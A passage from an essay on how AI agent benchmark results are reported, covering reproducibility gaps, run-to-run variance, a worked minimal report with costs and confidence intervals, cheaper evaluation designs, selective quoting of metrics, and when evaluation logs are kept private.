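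Reuel and colleagues made every field optional because earlier documentation forms had little uptake. They then applied their cards to about 102,000 published results for language models in general, not only agents. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature or the prompt. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually can't compare it with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold about half the time.

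These figures describe the problem well, but no evidence yet shows that publishing them changes anyone's behaviour. The cards also can't include measurements that evaluators never took, such as the spread in results between runs.

### What happened in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning had this argument years earlier. They often train neural networks to play video games or control simulated robots, and the result depends on the random seed used in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that they looked like results from two different algorithms.

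The paper became well known, but practice only partly changed. Three years later, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that most published results still compared averages without accounting for uncertainty. Researchers had also moved to benchmarks that needed more computing power, so they ran fewer seeds. Agarwal's team recommended statistics that work with only a few runs and released free software to calculate them.

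Researchers returned to old habits when they began training language model agents with the same methods. Of the ten methods that Zhong and colleagues tested in 2026, only one had repeated evaluations in its original paper. The precedent suggests that showing why good statistics matter isn't enough when repeated evaluations are expensive, and that making good statistics cheaper is at least as important.

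### A minimal report and its price

The following report is for an invented agent that attempted 500 tasks three times each. It solved 220 tasks every time, 60 twice, 50 once and 170 never, which makes 830 successes in 1,500 rollouts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model version, scaffold version, reasoning setting and token limit |
| Score (pass@1) | 55.3%, with a 95% interval of 51.4% to 59.2% for similar tasks |
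| Runs | 3, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs |
| pass^3 | 44.0% |
| Cost per task | $2.00 on average, $3.61 per solved task, at prices on a stated date |
| Rollouts | 830 solved, 655 failed, 15 infrastructure errors counted as failures, none excluded |
| Failures | Table below |
| Logs | Link to the stored rollouts |

Most entries can be calculated from the counts alone. For example, pass^3 is 220 divided by 500. Excluding the 15 infrastructure errors would raise the score only to 55.9%, so they hardly matter here.

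For the failure table, someone read 100 of the 655 ordinary failures, chosen at random:

| Cause | Count |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 34 |
| Missed a stated requirement | 22 |
| Lacked knowledge of the tool or subject | 19 |
| Flawed task or grader | 11 |
| Other or unclear | 14 |

The fourth row could change the score more than any other entry. Eleven out of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 19%, or 40 to 120 of the 655 failures. If the agent's work was correct in all of those, its score should be 3 to 8 points higher. The confidence interval around the 55.3% score doesn't include this error.

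The table shows the price for each number of runs at $2 per rollout, which is close to the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It also gives, in percentage points, the 95% margins of error and the smallest gap between two such agents that the runs would reliably detect on these 500 tasks.

| Runs | Price | Margin for similar tasks | Margin for these 500 tasks | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
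| 1 | $1,000 | ±4.4 | ±2.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | $3,000 | ±3.9 | ±1.4 | 2.8 |
| 9 | $9,000 | ±3.7 | ±0.8 | 1.6 |

The detectable gap assumes that both agents had the same number of runs, which doubles the cost if nobody has already run the other agent. With a single run, the evaluator also has to take the standard deviation from another study.

Three runs are a sensible default for a report on one agent. They give a rough measure of consistency, and spending another $6,000 on more runs would narrow the general margin by only 0.2 points. Nine runs make sense when two agents have close scores and the difference matters, or when a buyer needs to know how often the agent succeeds many times in a row.

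The failure table costs about the same for any number of runs, because a sample of 100 logs is enough. Labeling them takes 33 hours at 20 minutes per log, plus 10 hours for a second person to label 30 of them independently. At $50 an hour, the total is about $2,200, which is more than twice the price of a single run but a quarter of the price of nine. A language model could label all 670 unsuccessful rollouts for about $400 if one reading costs 30% as much as a rollout, as in the earlier example with Gemini 4 Neon, but people would still have to check some of its labels.

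The other entries are nearly free, since the harness already has the counts, costs and logs.

### Cheaper ways to get most of this

An evaluator who compares five agents can run each one once and then repeat only the close comparisons. Three runs of all five would cost $15,000. If only the top two are close, one run of each agent plus two more runs of those two costs $9,000. The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as close and how many repeats to run. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop as soon as the favoured agent is ahead. The leader after one run was probably also somewhat lucky, so the extra runs alone are a fairer test than an average that includes the first run.

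Repeating only a subset of the tasks saves even more. Running all 500 tasks once and then giving 100 of them four more attempts takes 900 rollouts and costs $1,800, compared with $5,000 for five full runs. This estimates pass^5 with a standard error of about 5 points, which is enough to distinguish a dependable agent from an erratic one. The 100 tasks should be a random sample drawn from many different projects. Repeating only the failed tasks would not show which of the successes were lucky. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, so a report should state which tasks had extra attempts.

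Evaluators can also save money by using other people's logs in place of some baseline runs. SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs with their results, according to Kirgis and colleagues. A borrowed baseline is a fair comparison only if the tasks, limits and grader were the same, which readers can check in the logs. Readers could not check this for the agent-training papers that shared 72 identical baseline numbers.

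### Small groups and rankings

Requiring nine runs would leave agent research to large companies, because a student with $1,000 can't pay for that many. This is the best objection to a fixed number of runs, but it doesn't apply to most of the minimal report. The student can still publish a single run with its margin of error, cost, counts and logs, but can't honestly claim a 2-point improvement from that run. Small groups also gain the most from published logs, which let them build on work that someone else has paid for.

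ISED advises disclosing information in proportion to a system's likely impact and risk. On that principle, a company that uses a benchmark to promote a model with millions of users should meet a higher standard than a student, and it can afford to.

Benchmark reports should include more than the final score, even though leaderboards have to rank agents and buyers have to choose one. A leaderboard can sort by pass@1, show the confidence interval for each score, and mark agents as tied when the data can't separate them. ISED gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions and have overlapping confidence intervals. Overlap is a crude test, because two models with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly on the same questions. In this example, the data probably can't separate the models, since the 4-point gap is only about one standard error.

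A benchmark score reported under a short name can also omit which questions were used and who reported the result. Reuel and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on "MATH", which their system traces to a particular set of advanced questions in MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The short version can stay in the headline as long as the full description is one click away.

### Selective quoting

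A report with more figures gives its publisher more chances to pick out a favorable one. An agent that loses on accuracy may win on pass^3, cost per solved task or median time. If two equally good agents are compared on ten independent measures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one difference looks significant at the 5% level. Real measures are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but a publisher could still find a favorable difference to advertise.

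Evaluators can guard against this by naming the main measure before the first run and always publishing the others in the same order. The International Network also advises them to record each change they make while refining an evaluation, with the reason and the effect on the results. A company can still quote its best figure in an advertisement, but anyone can then look up the rest. Publishing only a headline score doesn't prevent selection either, because the company may have chosen the scaffold, the token limit or the luckiest of several runs without anyone outside knowing.

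ISED warns that rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. For example, a developer who has to report cost per task could lower it by making the agent give up early. This is a good reason to require cost and accuracy together, and to allow measures that suit a particular benchmark.

### Logs that should stay private

Logs contain the tasks and sometimes the answers, so publishing them can spoil a benchmark. Future models may train on them and then score well from memory. ISED recommends keeping part of a test set private, and points out that keeping only a small part private isn't enough, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. The logs for the private tasks therefore have to stay private too. Logs of successful cyberattacks or work on dangerous pathogens are a more serious problem, because people could use them as instructions.

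Companies may also want to protect the prompts and tools in their scaffolds. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. ISED similarly distinguishes between three groups: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developers of the system, who may need the full details to fix it.

Confidentiality is a much weaker reason for withholding summaries. The number of runs, the interval, the cost per task and the count of crashed rollouts don't reveal any test questions. A failure table with broad categories reveals very little, and the publisher can describe a sensitive category in general terms. A company that withholds its logs can still publish nearly everything in the minimal report.

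Controlled access prevents outsiders from trying a different scoring rule or looking for shortcuts that the chosen evaluators missed. Outsiders also have to trust that those evaluators were free to report what they found. Benchmark maintainers could reduce these problems by releasing the logs when they retire a set of tasks, since the logs can no longer compromise the test. That wouldn't be safe for logs with dangerous contents, and it would come too late for anyone who had already chosen an agent based on its score.
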